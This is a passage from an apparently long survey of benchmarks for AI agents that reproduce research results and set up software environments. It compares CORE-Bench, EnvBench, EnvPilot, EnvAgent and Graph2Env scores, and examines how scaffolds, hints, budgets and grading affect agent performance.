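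The spending limit may also have contributed. An average attempt by CORE-Agent with GPT-4o cost $0.64 at Easy, $1.20 at Medium and $2.96 at Hard, with the same $4 limit at each level. The limit therefore cut short some of the attempts that failed at Hard, although raising it helped only a little.

It is also unclear whether agents would show a similar drop on ordinary repositories. CORE-Bench is easier in some ways, since every paper in it has code that is known to work and runs in under 45 minutes. But a capsule already preserves package versions, so researchers who publish one have less reason to list them elsewhere, and removing the Dockerfile may remove the only record of them.

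One capsule in the benchmark seems to be an example of this. Its folder had no `requirements.txt`, the usual list of Python packages, and the code needed version 0.6 of a package called `network-diffusion`. The agent installed version 0.14.4, which no longer had the component the code imports. It realized it might need an older version but couldn't find which one before its budget ran out. Siegel and colleagues note that this would be hard for a person too. They didn't test people at the Hard level, so there is no human score to compare with the agent's 21.5%.

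### Figures and R code

Even when given the finished output, the best agent failed 40% of the tasks. Much of this failure came from questions about figures. On the Easy level, CORE-Agent with GPT-4o answered 87.9% of the text questions correctly, but only 59.3% of the questions that required reading a figure, plot or table image. For GPT-4o mini, the scores were 81.8% and 37.8%.

Finding the right figure was part of the problem. One social science task asked for a p-value (a measure of how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect) from a plot in `Figure_A17.pdf`. The results folder held more than 30 similarly named files, so the names didn't show what each contained. The agent picked Figures 2 and 3, converted them to a format its image tool accepted, and asked the tool for the p-value. Neither figure contained it, but the tool inferred from some confidence intervals that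 the value was probably above 0.05, and the agent submitted "> 0.05".

An agent that has the code running can sometimes avoid this problem by changing the script to print the numbers behind a plot. At the Easy level, the agent has to work from the output it is given, so the figure gap there partly measures a skill that a person reproducing the paper might not need.

Agents also did much better on Python papers than on R papers. Siegel and colleagues suggest two reasons. One is that R packages can take much longer to install. The other, which is unrelated to setup, is that many R capsules produce a complete PDF manuscript that the agent has to search for the result.

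The figure gap probably also explains some of the language gap. Computer science papers are disproportionately in Python, and about two-thirds of them have only text questions. In social science and medicine, about two-thirds of the papers have only figure questions. (The published counts of question types add up to 91 papers instead of 90, probably because an earlier version of the benchmark, described on Princeton University's project website, *CORE*, had 91.) An R paper is therefore more likely to require reading a figure, regardless of how the language affects installation. Comparing Python and R papers that have only text questions would help separate the two effects, but a test set of 45 papers leaves few R papers to compare.

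Machine learning code is mostly in Python and usually prints its scores as text. On machine learning papers that met the same selection criteria, the agent would therefore probably have scored higher than its overall 21.5% at Hard.

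## Tests of environment setup alone: EnvBench and later work

When an agent fails a task in CORE-Bench, its score doesn't show whether it failed to install a package, ran the wrong command or misread a plot. SUPER's accuracy score and ML-Bench have the same limitation. Eliseeva and colleagues built EnvBench to test environment setup alone, so the test ends before anyone runs an experiment.

Testing only environment setup also makes a large benchmark practical. SUPER needed an expert's solution for each full task, but an automatic check of the environment needs no reference solution, so EnvBench could include 994 repositories. Another reason to automate setup is that developers of coding agents need many projects whose code runs, for training and testing. SWE-bench, a well-known test of bug fixing, covers only 12 Python repositories, and Kovrigin, Eliseeva and colleagues (2025), in *PIPer*,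 note that setting up even those took substantial manual effort.

### How EnvBench works

JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools, released EnvBench in March 2025. It has 329 repositories in Python and 665 in Java or Kotlin, two languages that run on the Java Virtual Machine (JVM).

EnvBench's repositories are general software projects, not research code. Each needed at least 1,000 commits (recorded changes), ten contributors, ten reported issues and ten stars, with its latest commit in 2024 or later. LinkBERT's repository, unchanged since 2022, would not have qualified. EnvBench therefore measures how well agents install maintained software, so it provides only indirect evidence about research code. Maintained projects are more likely to work with current packages, but they are also bigger than most research repositories, averaging 779 files in the Python set.

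The agent receives the whole repository and a description of a container that already has Python 3.8 to 3.13 and the common installers, and it returns a shell script. The evaluator copies the repository into a fresh container, runs the script and, if the script finishes without an error, checks the result. A Python repository passes if Pyright, which analyzes code without running it, can match every import to an installed package. A Java or Kotlin repository passes if its build command, `gradle build` or `mvn compile`, succeeds.

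Eliseeva and colleagues tested three methods. In the simplest, the model receives the file listing, the documentation and the configuration files in a single prompt and writes a script in one reply. The Bash Agent can run up to 30 commands in a container and read their output, and its script consists of the commands that succeeded. The third is a reduced version of Installamatic, an earlier setup agent.

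| Method | Python, GPT-4o | Python, GPT-4o mini | JVM, GPT-4o | JVM, GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bash Agent | 6.69% | 5.47% | 29.47% | 26.77% |
| Single prompt | 5.47% | 4.56% | 8.57% | 11.13% |
| Installamatic, without repairs | 4.86% | 2.74% | 1.35% | 3.01% |

Letting GPT-4o run commands more than tripled its score on the JVM projects but only raised the number of Python repositories that passed from 18 to 22. This is probably because a failed Java build prints an error that the agent can act on, while a Python installation can finish normally with many imports unresolved. The Bash Agent's Python scripts ended without an error in 310 of 329 repositories, but only 22 of those passed the import check.

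The methods handled tablib, a Python library for tabular data, differently. Its README has no installation instructions, but its `pyproject.toml` configuration file specifies Python 3.9 or later and lists groups of optional packages. With GPT-4o mini, the Bash Agent read this file and installed everything with the option `.[all]`. The single-prompt script ran without errors but missed the optional packages. Installamatic chose Python 3.8.18, which is too old, and tried unsuccessfully to install the packages through Ubuntu's package manager.

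### How the choice of repositories lowers the score

Eliseeva and colleagues arrived at the 329 Python repositories by running their fixed installation script on 391 and removing the 62 that it configured. For Java and Kotlin, they started with 977 repositories and removed the 309 that a similar script configured, along with three that they couldn't process. The published scores therefore describe only projects on which a fixed script had already failed.

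Suppose a user runs the fixed script first and calls the Bash Agent only if the check fails. On the original sample, this combination would configure

$$\frac{62 + 22}{391} \approx 21.5\% \text{ of the Python repositories}$$

$$\frac{309 + 196}{977} \approx 51.7\% \text{ of the JVM repositories.}$$

These figures are much higher than 6.69% and 29.47%, though the agent's work is the same. They also show that the agent added 5.6 percentage points to the script's score for Python and 20.1 for JVM. The agent's own score on the original sample is unknown because the team didn't run the agent on the repositories they had removed.

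The team had also dropped every repository that contained Docker files, including 352 Python projects. Some of those were probably easy to set up too, since a Dockerfile can record a working environment. But an earlier filter had excluded repositories that hold several separate projects, which are harder to set up. So even 21.5% isn't an estimate for Python software in general.

The import check also lowers the Python score. Two members of the team, both experienced Python developers, wrote setup scripts for 30 randomly chosen repositories. All 30 scripts ran without errors, but only 20 repositories passed. Some of the failing repositories contained leftover references to Python 2 modules, which no Python 3 environment can supply. Others had imports that are determined only when the code runs, which Pyright can't follow. A perfect agent might therefore score around 67% on EnvBench's Python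 set, although 30 repositories give only a rough estimate. The best automatic method passed three of the same 30.

### What counts as a working environment

A setup test needs a rule for deciding when the environment is ready. Researchers use several, listed below from least to most demanding for a typical project.

| Check | What the evaluator does | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Imports resolve | Looks for a matching package for every import, without running the code | Package versions, drivers, services, settings and data |
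| Project builds | Compiles the code | Anything that appears only when the program runs |
| Tests pass | Runs the project's own tests | Code that the tests don't cover |
| Target experiment runs | Runs the command that produces the result | The arguments, the data or the reported number |

A Python program that keeps its records in a PostgreSQL database connects to it through a client package, such as `psycopg2`. Once the agent has installed that package, the import resolves and EnvBench's check passes. But the database server is a separate program, and if the agent hasn't started it, the first function that opens a connection fails.

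Pan, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction*, built environments for 200 Python repositories, half of them from EnvBench, and then ran the projects' tests. Among the tests that failed in environments where every test file had loaded, 55.6% stopped with an `OperationalError`, mostly because a service such as PostgreSQL wasn't running. Another 21.9% raised a `RuntimeError`, typically because a setting such as an environment variable was missing.

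Machine learning code can also pass an import check when it can't run on the available GPU. For example, LinkBERT's old PyTorch build would pass on a machine with an H100, but it couldn't train the model on that GPU.

The import check can also fail a usable environment. Kovrigin and colleagues read the scripts that GPT-4o wrote for 40 EnvBench repositories. In 22.5% of the repositories, the scripts left out optional development packages, such as testing tools or linters, which check code style. An experiment can run without a linter. In 25% of the repositories, the scripts had a more serious fault. They didn't install packages that the code used but the configuration files didn't list.

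Running the tests is more informative, but many research repositories have training scripts and no test suite. Where tests exist, evaluations differ in what they count as success. The original evaluation of Installamatic required one passing test. Repo2Run, a setup agent for Python, requires the testing tool pytest to load every test file and list its tests without running them. *EnvPilot* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) requires the tests to run to the end but accepts failures, since a failing test may reflect a bug in the project.

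Pan and colleagues applied two of these rules to the same environments. The first was Repo2Run's, and the second was the share of the project's tests that pass, out of a fixed total. Because the total is fixed, an environment can't raise its score by failing to load some of the tests. An environment that loads and passes only 40 of a project's 100 tests scores 40%. Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, met Repo2Run's rule in 71.5% of the repositories, but on average only 50.3% of a project's tests passed.

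A benchmark for reproducing papers needs to check whether the target experiment runs. EnvBench can't do this because a general software project usually has no target experiment. An agent that passes a setup test has completed only the first stage of a task in SUPER or CORE-Bench.

### Early setup agents and the role of feedback

Installamatic, which Milliken, Kang and Yoo published in 2024, searches a repository for files about installation and summarises them. It then writes a Dockerfile, tries to build it and uses the errors to revise it. According to Eliseeva and colleagues, it set up 21 of 40 popular Python repositories.

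Eliseeva and colleagues allowed Installamatic only one version of the script, with no repairs, which helps explain its poor results on EnvBench. Another reason they suggest is that Installamatic relies on written documentation, which was probably better in the repositories of its original test, which averaged 19,000 stars. Chen and colleagues also ran it without feedback from the environment, and it set up none of their 112 projects.

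ExecutionAgent, which Bouzenia and Pradel released in the same year, first asks a model for guidance on the project's language and tools and adds the answer to the agent's prompt. The agent then runs commands, reads shortened versions of the output and changes the setup in response until the tests run. It produces a Dockerfile and a script. Eliseeva and colleagues report that ExecutionAgent correctly configured 33 of 50 projects, which were divided equally among five programming languages.

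*RepoLaunch* (2026) describes a system with three stages:

1. In *preparation*, it reads the main configuration files and chooses a suitable base image, the starting point for the container.
2. In *build*, an agent installs the dependencies and tries the tests.
3. In *management*, it works out a command for rebuilding the project after someone edits the code, a command for running the tests, and a small program that turns the test output into a list of results.

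RepoLaunch also has a proxy, which Chen and colleagues call a "Time Machine", that counters version drift by steering the installer towards package versions from when the code was written. This could be especially useful for research repositories, where authors often leave versions unpinned. In the LinkBERT example, it could have kept the three unpinned packages close to their 2022 versions.

Repo2Run handles only Python. Its agent chooses a Python version, resolves conflicts and repairs errors inside a container, then writes the successful commands into a Dockerfile. SetupBench, a 2025 benchmark by Arora, Jang and Zilouchian Moghaddam, tests whether software engineering agents can set up a development environment. *Change2Task* (2026) cites SetupBench and EnvBench as evidence that setup obstacles persist.

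### EnvPilot: notes from earlier repairs

The agents above generally start from scratch on each repository, even when they have solved the same problem in another one. EnvPilot adds a memory of earlier repairs to SWE-Agent, one of the scaffolds used in the SUPER experiments.

To build the memory, Chen and colleagues collected 781 logs of agents setting up other projects. A language model condensed them into 667 notes, each with a problem, an explanation of the fix and a command. In one note, the problem is that Rust's build tool stopped because the file `libgcc_s.so.1` was missing, the explanation is that the `libgcc` package supplies the file, and the command is `apk add libgcc`.

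For a new repository, EnvPilot works as follows:

1. A model reads the documentation and configuration files and lists the language version, the package manager and the commands for building and testing.
2. From this profile, it writes several questions about problems that are likely to occur, such as whether PyTorch 1.8 is compatible with Python 3.9.
3. A search ranks the notes by their similarity to each question.
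4. The system merges the rankings and puts the top ten notes in the agent's prompt.
5. The agent sets up the project in a container, with a limit of 50 turns.
6. Another model reads the log and judges whether the tests ran to the end.

The fourth step scores each note $e$ by adding up its results over the $n$ questions:

$$\text{Score}(e) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{\text{rank}_i(e) + 60}$$

A note that comes first for one question and doesn't appear for any other scores 1/61, or about 0.016. A note that comes third for three questions scores 3/63, or about 0.048. The formula therefore favours advice relevant to several of the expected problems.

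Chen and colleagues tested EnvPilot on AES-Bench, their set of 112 tasks from popular projects in nine programming languages, and on ExecutionAgent's 50 projects. All the agents in the table below used the same models.

| Agent | AES-Bench, DeepSeek-V3 | AES-Bench, GPT-4o mini | ExecutionAgent's projects, DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnvPilot | 75.0% | 46.4% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Agent | 62.5% | 24.1% | 56.0% |
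| RepoLaunch | 55.4% | 40.2% | 50.0% |
| ExecutionAgent | 43.8% | 23.2% | 36.0% |

The model that judged the logs agreed with human experts in 98% of 460 cases, so grading errors can't explain much of EnvPilot's lead. EnvPilot's memory seems to help, since SWE-Agent is essentially the same agent without it. The memory adds almost no cost, at about six cents per repository with DeepSeek-V3.

The 75% success rate calls for some caution because it came from using ten notes, the best of five settings the team tried on AES-Bench itself. Success fell to 68.75% with five notes and 71.43% with twenty. The benefit also varied by language, and in C and C++ projects the memory lowered the success rate from 68% to 60%. AES-Bench has only 12 Python tasks, and EnvPilot and Repo2Run each solved eight of them with the same model, so these results give no reason to prefer EnvPilot for Python research code.

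ExecutionAgent's 36% is far below the 66% (33 of 50 projects) that its developers reported. Chen and colleagues point out that the original test didn't fix the version of each project, so the projects may have changed since. Differences in the model, the limits or the success rule could also have contributed to the gap.

### EnvAgent: a test that includes research artifacts

*EnvAgent* (Cheng, Low and colleagues, 2026) tests its agent on a benchmark also named EnvBench, which uses different repositories and checks from the JetBrains benchmark. Of its 54 repositories, 33 are popular software projects and 21 are research artifacts from Trovi, a site for sharing reproducible experiments. The artifacts are mostly in Python and C or C++, and a few concern machine learning, including one for TabPFN, a neural network for tables of data.

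EnvAgent uses separate language model prompts to scan the repository for relevant files, record the machine's processor, memory and GPU, and write a plan. A further step adjusts the plan to the hardware. The system then writes a Dockerfile, builds it and starts the container. If this fails, a model summarises the errors and proposes changes for the next attempt. Ordinary code handles routine work such as creating folders and saving logs.

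An environment counts as executable if the image builds and runs without critical errors. The evaluator then checks each executable environment against requirements that the researchers wrote for that repository, such as a tool being present or a build command succeeding. There are 2,108 checks in total. The composite score is the share of environments that are executable multiplied by the average check score of those executable environments.

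| Model | EnvAgent, executable | Codex or Claude Code, executable | EnvAgent, composite | Codex or Claude Code, composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48 of 54 | 21 of 54 | 70.1% | 26.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36 of 54 | 28 of 54 | 53.4% | 22.3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 49 of 54 | 25 of 54 | 74.0% | 30.1% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 41 of 54 | 20 of 54 | 50.6% | 18.2% |

On average, EnvAgent produced 43.5 executable environments and the general-purpose agents produced 23.5. The general-purpose agents were Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for the two GPT models and Claude Code for the two Claude models. With Claude Opus 4, EnvAgent's working environments met about 82% of the weighted requirements (the composite score divided by the executable rate), so a container that starts may still lack things the project needs.

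The comparison puts Codex and Claude Code at a disadvantage because the prompt asked them to create a Dockerfile that would work when built, but didn't tell them to build it. With Claude Opus 4, Claude Code spent an average of 84 seconds per repository, while EnvAgent spent 43 minutes. The general-purpose agents wrote only about 200 to 300 tokens per repository, so they can't have done much testing and repair. Much of EnvAgent's advantage probably comes from building the Dockerfile and trying again, and a different prompt might have led the other agents to do the same.

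The extra work makes EnvAgent expensive. With Claude Opus 4, it cost $10.50 per repository, compared with $0.58 for Claude Code. With GPT-4.1, the costs were $2.66 and $0.75. Cheng and colleagues chose cheaper models because a strong model can hide weaknesses in the program around it. The results therefore don't show how much EnvAgent would add to the best models of 2026.

### General-purpose agents with a newer model

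Pan and colleagues gave Claude Code a fuller task, prompting it to inspect the repository, install its dependencies and record the working setup in a Dockerfile. They ran every agent with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an inexpensive 2026 model, and allowed 100 model calls and two hours per repository. When choosing repositories, they favoured those that a screening agent had failed to configure within ten steps.

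| Method | Repositories where all tests load | Average share of tests that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Graph2Env | 81.0% | 59.3% |
| Claude Code | 71.5% | 50.3% |
| SetupX | 52.5% | 45.9% |
| SWE-agent | 50.0% | 35.6% |
| RAT | 44.0% | 40.4% |
| Repo2Run | 42.5% | 34.7% |
| pipreqs (no language model) | 10.0% | 11.6% |

Claude Code did better than SetupX, RAT and Repo2Run, three agents designed specifically for setup. A specialised agent is therefore not always the better choice, and Claude Code's low scores in the EnvAgent experiment are probably due more to the prompt than to the agent.

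Graph2Env, Pan and colleagues' own system, keeps a record of what the project requires and what it already has. Before the agent starts, ordinary code reads the imports and configuration files and builds a graph of packages, system libraries, services and settings, linked by their dependencies. The system turns the graph into a script that installs prerequisites first. When something fails, the agent updates both the graph and the script.

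The record helps with mistakes like one that Repo2Run made in the Wegent project. The code imports a module named `docx`, but the package that provides it is `python-docx`. Repo2Run had seen the correct name earlier in a configuration file, but lost track of it and installed the wrong package.

Graph2Env also repeats the whole installation in an empty container before it accepts an environment. In the final evaluation, one of its Dockerfiles failed to build, compared with 22 of Claude Code's and 33 of Repo2Run's. After an hour of repairs to one container, an agent may have a working environment but no accurate record of how to recreate it, and others need that record to check a researcher's result.

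Data and machine learning projects made up 46 of the 200 repositories and were among the hardest for Graph2Env, Claude Code and Repo2Run. Graph2Env ran out of time or turns on 16 repositories, mostly machine learning projects and projects with several services. Their packages are large and slow to install, and repeating the installation takes even more time.

The 71.5% and 81.0% aren't directly comparable with the 6.69% from 2025, because the check, the model and half of the repositories are different. But they make 6.69% an unreasonable estimate of how often a current agent can prepare a Python project. The DeepSeek scores may themselves understate what agents can do in 2026. Pan and colleagues used Claude Code with the stronger Claude Opus 5 to establish how many tests each project has. It prepared the reference environments in a median of seven minutes, at a median cost of $1.05. These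 runs don't give a success rate for Opus 5, because the benchmark needed a reference for every repository.

### Small models trained for setup

Kovrigin and colleagues tried to get similar results from a model small enough to run on a personal computer. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), in two stages. They first trained it to imitate 2,500 scripts from a model four times its size, all of which had run without errors. They then used reinforcement learning, with GPT-4.1 predicting whether each script would run and how many imports would remain unresolved, so that they didn't have to run every script in a container. A reply without a script scored −1, a script that GPT-4.1 predicted would fail scored 0, and any other script scored 1 minus 0.01 for each predicted unresolved import, with a minimum of 0.

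The resulting model, PIPer, writes one setup script without seeing any errors. On EnvBench's Python set, it configured an average of 19 of 329 repositories per run, up from 2.6 before training. GPT-4o also averaged 19 with the same single prompt, and GPT-5 averaged 25. PIPer had trained on 228 of these repositories, though without seeing correct answers. Repo2Run's 420 repositories allow a cleaner comparison because none of them are in EnvBench. Given five attempts at each, PIPer succeeded on 103, GPT-5 on 106 and the original Qwen3-8B on 32. The training didn't carry over to longer tasks. On Terminal-Bench, where a model runs a series of commands and reads the output, PIPer solved four of 80 tasks and the original Qwen3-8B solved eight. Kovrigin and colleagues call this reasonable performance and a sign of better general terminal skills, which is hard to reconcile with a score that fell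 by half. PIPer can write a first setup script cheaply, but another agent would have to repair the script when it fails.

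## How the agent program, hints and budget change the score

Several research teams have kept the language model fixed and varied other factors, such as the scaffold, prompt hints, spending limit or number of attempts. Some of these changes did not affect the score, while others changed it by more than 40 percentage points. Most of the evidence comes from CORE-Bench Hard, the most difficult level of CORE-Bench.

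### Hints and a check on the answer file

With GPT-4o, AutoGPT solved three of the 45 test papers at the Hard level, and CORE-Agent, a modified version of AutoGPT, solved almost ten on average. Siegel and colleagues made the changes in a few days. They spent most of that time reading logs of failed attempts, then wrote a fix for each common mistake.

| Problem with AutoGPT | Change in CORE-Agent |
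|---|---|
| It left out `report.json`, or gave the answers in it the wrong names | A program checks the file |
| It installed packages one by one as errors appeared, without a plan | A hint to work out and install the dependencies before running the code |
| Its command tool didn't support environment variables | A hint to write out full paths |
| It took results from the wrong file without looking at the others | Hints to list the whole results folder and read the most relevant files |

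The file check has little to do with reproducing research, but without it an agent that ran the code correctly and saved the right number under the wrong name would score zero. Some of the gain therefore probably came from finding and submitting answers. On the Easy level, where the agent runs no code, the changes raised GPT-4o's score from 35.6% to 60.0%. If they had helped only with finding and submitting answers, the Hard score should have risen by about the same factor, from 6.7% to 11%. It rose to 21.5%, so the hints about installing and running code probably helped too. This calculation is rough because the starting Hard score represents only three solved papers.

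Siegel and colleagues expected stronger models to need fewer such changes, but a year later the changes still helped most models. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared CORE-Agent on CORE-Bench Hard with a "generalist" scaffold that uses the same prompts and tools for every benchmark. CORE-Agent scored higher in nine of 12 comparisons.

In SUPER, the file-editing command that ReAct-SUPER adds to plain ReAct raised GPT-4o's accuracy by about five points on the masked sub-problems and two on the full tasks.

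### Larger budgets and second attempts

Siegel and colleagues raised the limit on each attempt from $4 to $10 on the training papers to see whether the lower limit had held the agent back. CORE-Agent's score with GPT-4o rose from 26% to 31%, or about two more papers out of 45, and its score with GPT-4o mini didn't change.

Raising the spending limit helped so little because successful attempts finished early. With GPT-4o, a successful attempt cost $0.54 on average and a failed one $2.59. Failed attempts had often got stuck repeatedly installing the same library, and they stayed stuck under the higher limit. With limits below about $2.50, GPT-4o mini did better than GPT-4o because the same money bought more than 20 times as many tokens.

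Starting again from scratch looks like a better use of money than letting a stuck attempt continue. On the test papers, running CORE-Agent with GPT-4o three times instead of once raised the share solved at least once by nine percentage points, while raising the cost limit from $4 to $10 on a different set of papers added five. Three attempts at $4 cost at most $12, close to the $10 limit. The different papers make the comparison less certain, and a user running three attempts would still have to recognise the right answer.

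*SUPER* also tests retries with reflection, in which the model considers what went wrong before trying again. With these retries, ReAct-SUPER's accuracy on the masked set rose from 41.6% to 45.4%, about as much as the editing command had added.

A model can also do more reasoning before it acts. Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher reasoning settings in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. In 21 of them, accuracy was the same or lower at the higher setting. On the project's *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 51.1% without extended reasoning and at best 42.2% with a high setting. These are single runs that differ by four papers, so they don't show that extended reasoning lowered the score, but they give no sign that it helped.

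### From 21% to "solved"

CORE-Agent scored 21.5% with GPT-4o in September 2024. On the leaderboard, which collects later results on the same 45 papers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (released in February 2025) reached 37.8% and Opus 4.1 (August 2025) reached 51.1%. Not all of that rise is due to the models, because the 2025 scores come from a version of CORE-Agent that the team had rebuilt on smolagents, a software library for agents.

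Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025 and scored 42.2% with CORE-Agent, lower than its predecessor's score. The following week, Nicholas Carlini told the team that the model did far better in a scaffold he had built around Claude Code. The team spent three days checking his results and published *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* on 3 December. The leaderboard's *Claude Code* page lists four models that ran in Carlini's scaffold. The table below compares their results with the CORE-Agent scores in the December statement. Costs are for all 45 papers.

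| Model | CORE-Agent | Cost | Claude Code | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.3% | $100 | 46.7% | $66 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | $412 | 42.2% | $332 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.4% | $92 | 62.2% | $68 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | $153–169 | 77.8% | $87 |

Each score is from one run, so the four-paper difference for Opus 4.1 could be chance, but the 16-paper difference for Opus 4.5 is too large to be. The scaffold also changes which model looks better. Opus 4.5 appears worse than Opus 4.1 in CORE-Agent, but it solves almost twice as many papers as Opus 4.1 in Claude Code. Claude Code was also cheaper with every model.

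The last step, from 78% to 95%, came from regrading. The automatic grader had passed 35 of Opus 4.5's 45 answers. The team then checked the answers by hand, found eight tasks on which the grader or the wording of the question was at fault, and accepted the model's answers on all eight. It dropped a ninth task because the paper's code downloads a dataset from an address that no longer works. Adding eight passes to the original 35 would give 43 of 44, but the statement reports two failures, and the leaderboard's 95.5% matches 42 of 44, perhaps because the grader had already passed one of the eight.

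Under the same automatic grading, CORE-Agent scores 42% and the other agent program scores 78%. The 95% includes manual regrading, which the team does not report for the CORE-Agent run, so it shouldn't be compared with the 42%.

The developers weren't sure what caused the gap. They suggested that Anthropic had tuned the Claude 4.5 models to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, hindered stronger ones.

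### The same models on corrected tasks

In 2026, Nadgir and colleagues ran a broader comparison on CORE-Bench v1.1, a set of 39 tasks they made by removing or repairing faulty tasks and adding ten new ones. They tested three models, each in three scaffolds: CORE-Agent, the open-source coding agent OpenCode, and the model maker's own program.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Maker's own scaffold | OpenCode |
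|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 94.9% (Codex CLI) | 84.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 89.7% (Claude Code) | 82.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 92.3% (Claude Code) | 82.1% |

Reasoning settings differed between some of these runs. GPT-5.4 used medium effort in CORE-Agent and Codex CLI but high effort in OpenCode. The Claude models used extended reasoning in Claude Code but not in CORE-Agent.

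The time limits differed much more. CORE-Agent had up to five hours for each task, and the other scaffolds had 45 minutes. This makes GPT-5.4's result more striking, since it solved 20 tasks in CORE-Agent and 37 in Codex CLI. For Opus 4.6, the unequal limits could explain the whole difference, so its perfect score in CORE-Agent is poor evidence that this scaffold suits it better. It solved only three fewer tasks in Claude Code, where five of the seven failures across both Claude models were timeouts.

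It is evidence against the idea that CORE-Agent's instructions hold back strong models in general, and so are Opus 4.5's results. Opus 4.5's score with CORE-Agent rose from 42.2% in November 2025 to 82.1% here, and Claude Code's lead shrank from 16 of 45 tasks to three of 39. The better grading, the changed tasks and the five-hour limit could all have contributed, but nobody has measured their separate effects. The doubling with Claude Code that made news in December 2025 was real on the tasks and grading used then, but it probably overstated how much Opus 4.5 depends on Claude Code.

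OpenAI's models seem to have a more lasting problem with CORE-Agent. On the leaderboard in 2025, GPT-5 ran in CORE-Agent and the generalist scaffold, both of which use smolagents, and scored at most 26.7%. In Codex CLI, it scored 84.6% on the corrected tasks. The corrections are unlikely to explain the whole difference, since regrading added only 18 points for Opus 4.5. Bragg and colleagues also found that GPT-5 did poorly on coding tasks in Smolagents Coder, a scaffold from the same library.

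The logs give some idea of how the scaffold affects results. In CORE-Agent, GPT-5.4 exchanged about 37 messages on tasks it solved and 36 on tasks it failed, so it didn't work longer when a task was hard. In Codex CLI, it used about 75 messages on the tasks it had failed in CORE-Agent but now solved. Where the models looked for answers also varied with the scaffold. GPT-5.4 got the answer by reading an image of a figure in 56% of its CORE-Agent runs, compared with 1% in Codex CLI. For Opus 4.6, the shares were 31% in CORE-Agent and 3% in Claude Code, where it more often took the number from the text that the authors' code printed.

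Updating the scaffold can lower the score even when the model stays the same. Nadgir and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 scored "about 40% higher" in version 0.122 of Codex CLI than in version 0.130.0. It scored 87.2% in the older version, so it scored roughly 47% in the newer one if they mean percentage points, or 62% if they mean a relative increase. They don't say which. In the newer version, the agent ran about two-thirds as many commands and wrote a quarter as much output.

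### When two scaffolds fail on different tasks

Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39 tasks (82.1%) in the CORE-Agent scaffold and the same number in OpenCode, but the outcomes differed on 12 tasks. Each scaffold solved six tasks that the other failed, a pattern called complementary failures, and only one task went unsolved in both.

Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 each solved every task in at least one of the scaffolds, so choosing the right scaffold for each task would give either model a score of 100%. Nadgir and colleagues take this as a sign that scaffolds change which tasks a model can solve.

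For Opus 4.5, chance could produce the same pattern. If each scaffold failed seven tasks at random, the expected number of shared failures would be

$$\frac{7 \times 7}{39} \approx 1.3,$$

and they shared one. Two runs of the same scaffold might disagree almost as often. The team reports repeated runs only for agents in Codex CLI, so there is no baseline for CORE-Agent or OpenCode.

The evidence from GPT-5.4 is stronger. At the same reasoning setting, Codex CLI solved every task that CORE-Agent solved, plus 17 of the 19 that CORE-Agent failed. Random variation between runs would have made Codex CLI fail at least a few of the tasks that CORE-Agent solved, so the difference came from the scaffold.

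### Cost, repeated runs and stated confidence

In Codex CLI, GPT-5.3-Codex at medium effort and GPT-5.4 at high effort both solved 38 of the 39 tasks, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less. Raising GPT-5.4's effort from low to the highest setting improved its score only from 36 tasks to 38, and letting it run several subagents at once made no consistent difference.

The scaffold also affects the price. An agent resends its growing history to the model at every step, and model companies charge less for text they have recently processed and stored, or *cached*. Codex CLI uses this discount heavily with some models, while CORE-Agent doesn't use it at all. Agents can therefore rank differently by dollars than by tokens.

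Getting a similar score has also become cheaper. In 2024, CORE-Agent with GPT-4o cost about $133 for the 45 test papers and solved 21.5% of them. On the leaderboard, CORE-Agent with DeepSeek V3.1, an open model from August 2025, solved 20.0% for $12.55.

Nearly every score in this section comes from a single run, and only two of the leaderboard's 49 entries have a second run. To measure how much results vary, Nadgir and colleagues ran five OpenAI models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, five more times each in Codex CLI. On average, 93% of the attempts succeeded. The most accurate model was also the most consistent, both in whether it solved a given task and in how many tokens it used.

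Part of that link is arithmetic. If an agent solves each task with probability $p$, independently each time, two runs give the same outcome with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

Two independent runs that each succeed with probability $p$ have the same outcome 50% of the time when $p$ is 0.5 and 87% of the time when $p$ is 0.93. An agent that rarely fails will therefore look consistent for that reason alone. For a user, that consistency is still a large improvement on 2024, when CORE-Agent with GPT-4o solved four of the 45 papers in all three of its runs.

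After each of the repeated runs, the team asked the agent how confident it was in its answer. Its average confidence was 32.1%, far below its 93% success rate. Confidence fell as the number of failed commands rose, but that number was unrelated to whether the final answer was right.

Nadgir and colleagues found that no agent's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than random guessing. Each model had only about 14 failures on average, so the researchers could have missed a weak relationship between confidence and correctness, but they would probably have found a strong one.

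Running two scaffolds and comparing their answers might be a better check. In the example with Opus 4.5, CORE-Agent and OpenCode were both right on 26 tasks. A user who accepted only matching answers would have had to investigate the 12 tasks where only one was right, and would have accepted at most one wrong result. This costs twice as much, and nobody has tested it on papers whose answers were unknown.

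### What one score says about a model

A low score is weak evidence that a model can't do the tasks until someone has tried it with other scaffolds. Anyone who judged GPT-5 by its score of 26.7% in 2025 would have badly underestimated it. A high score is more informative because it shows that the model can do the tasks with at least one scaffold, provided that the agent ran the code and didn't find the answer some other way.

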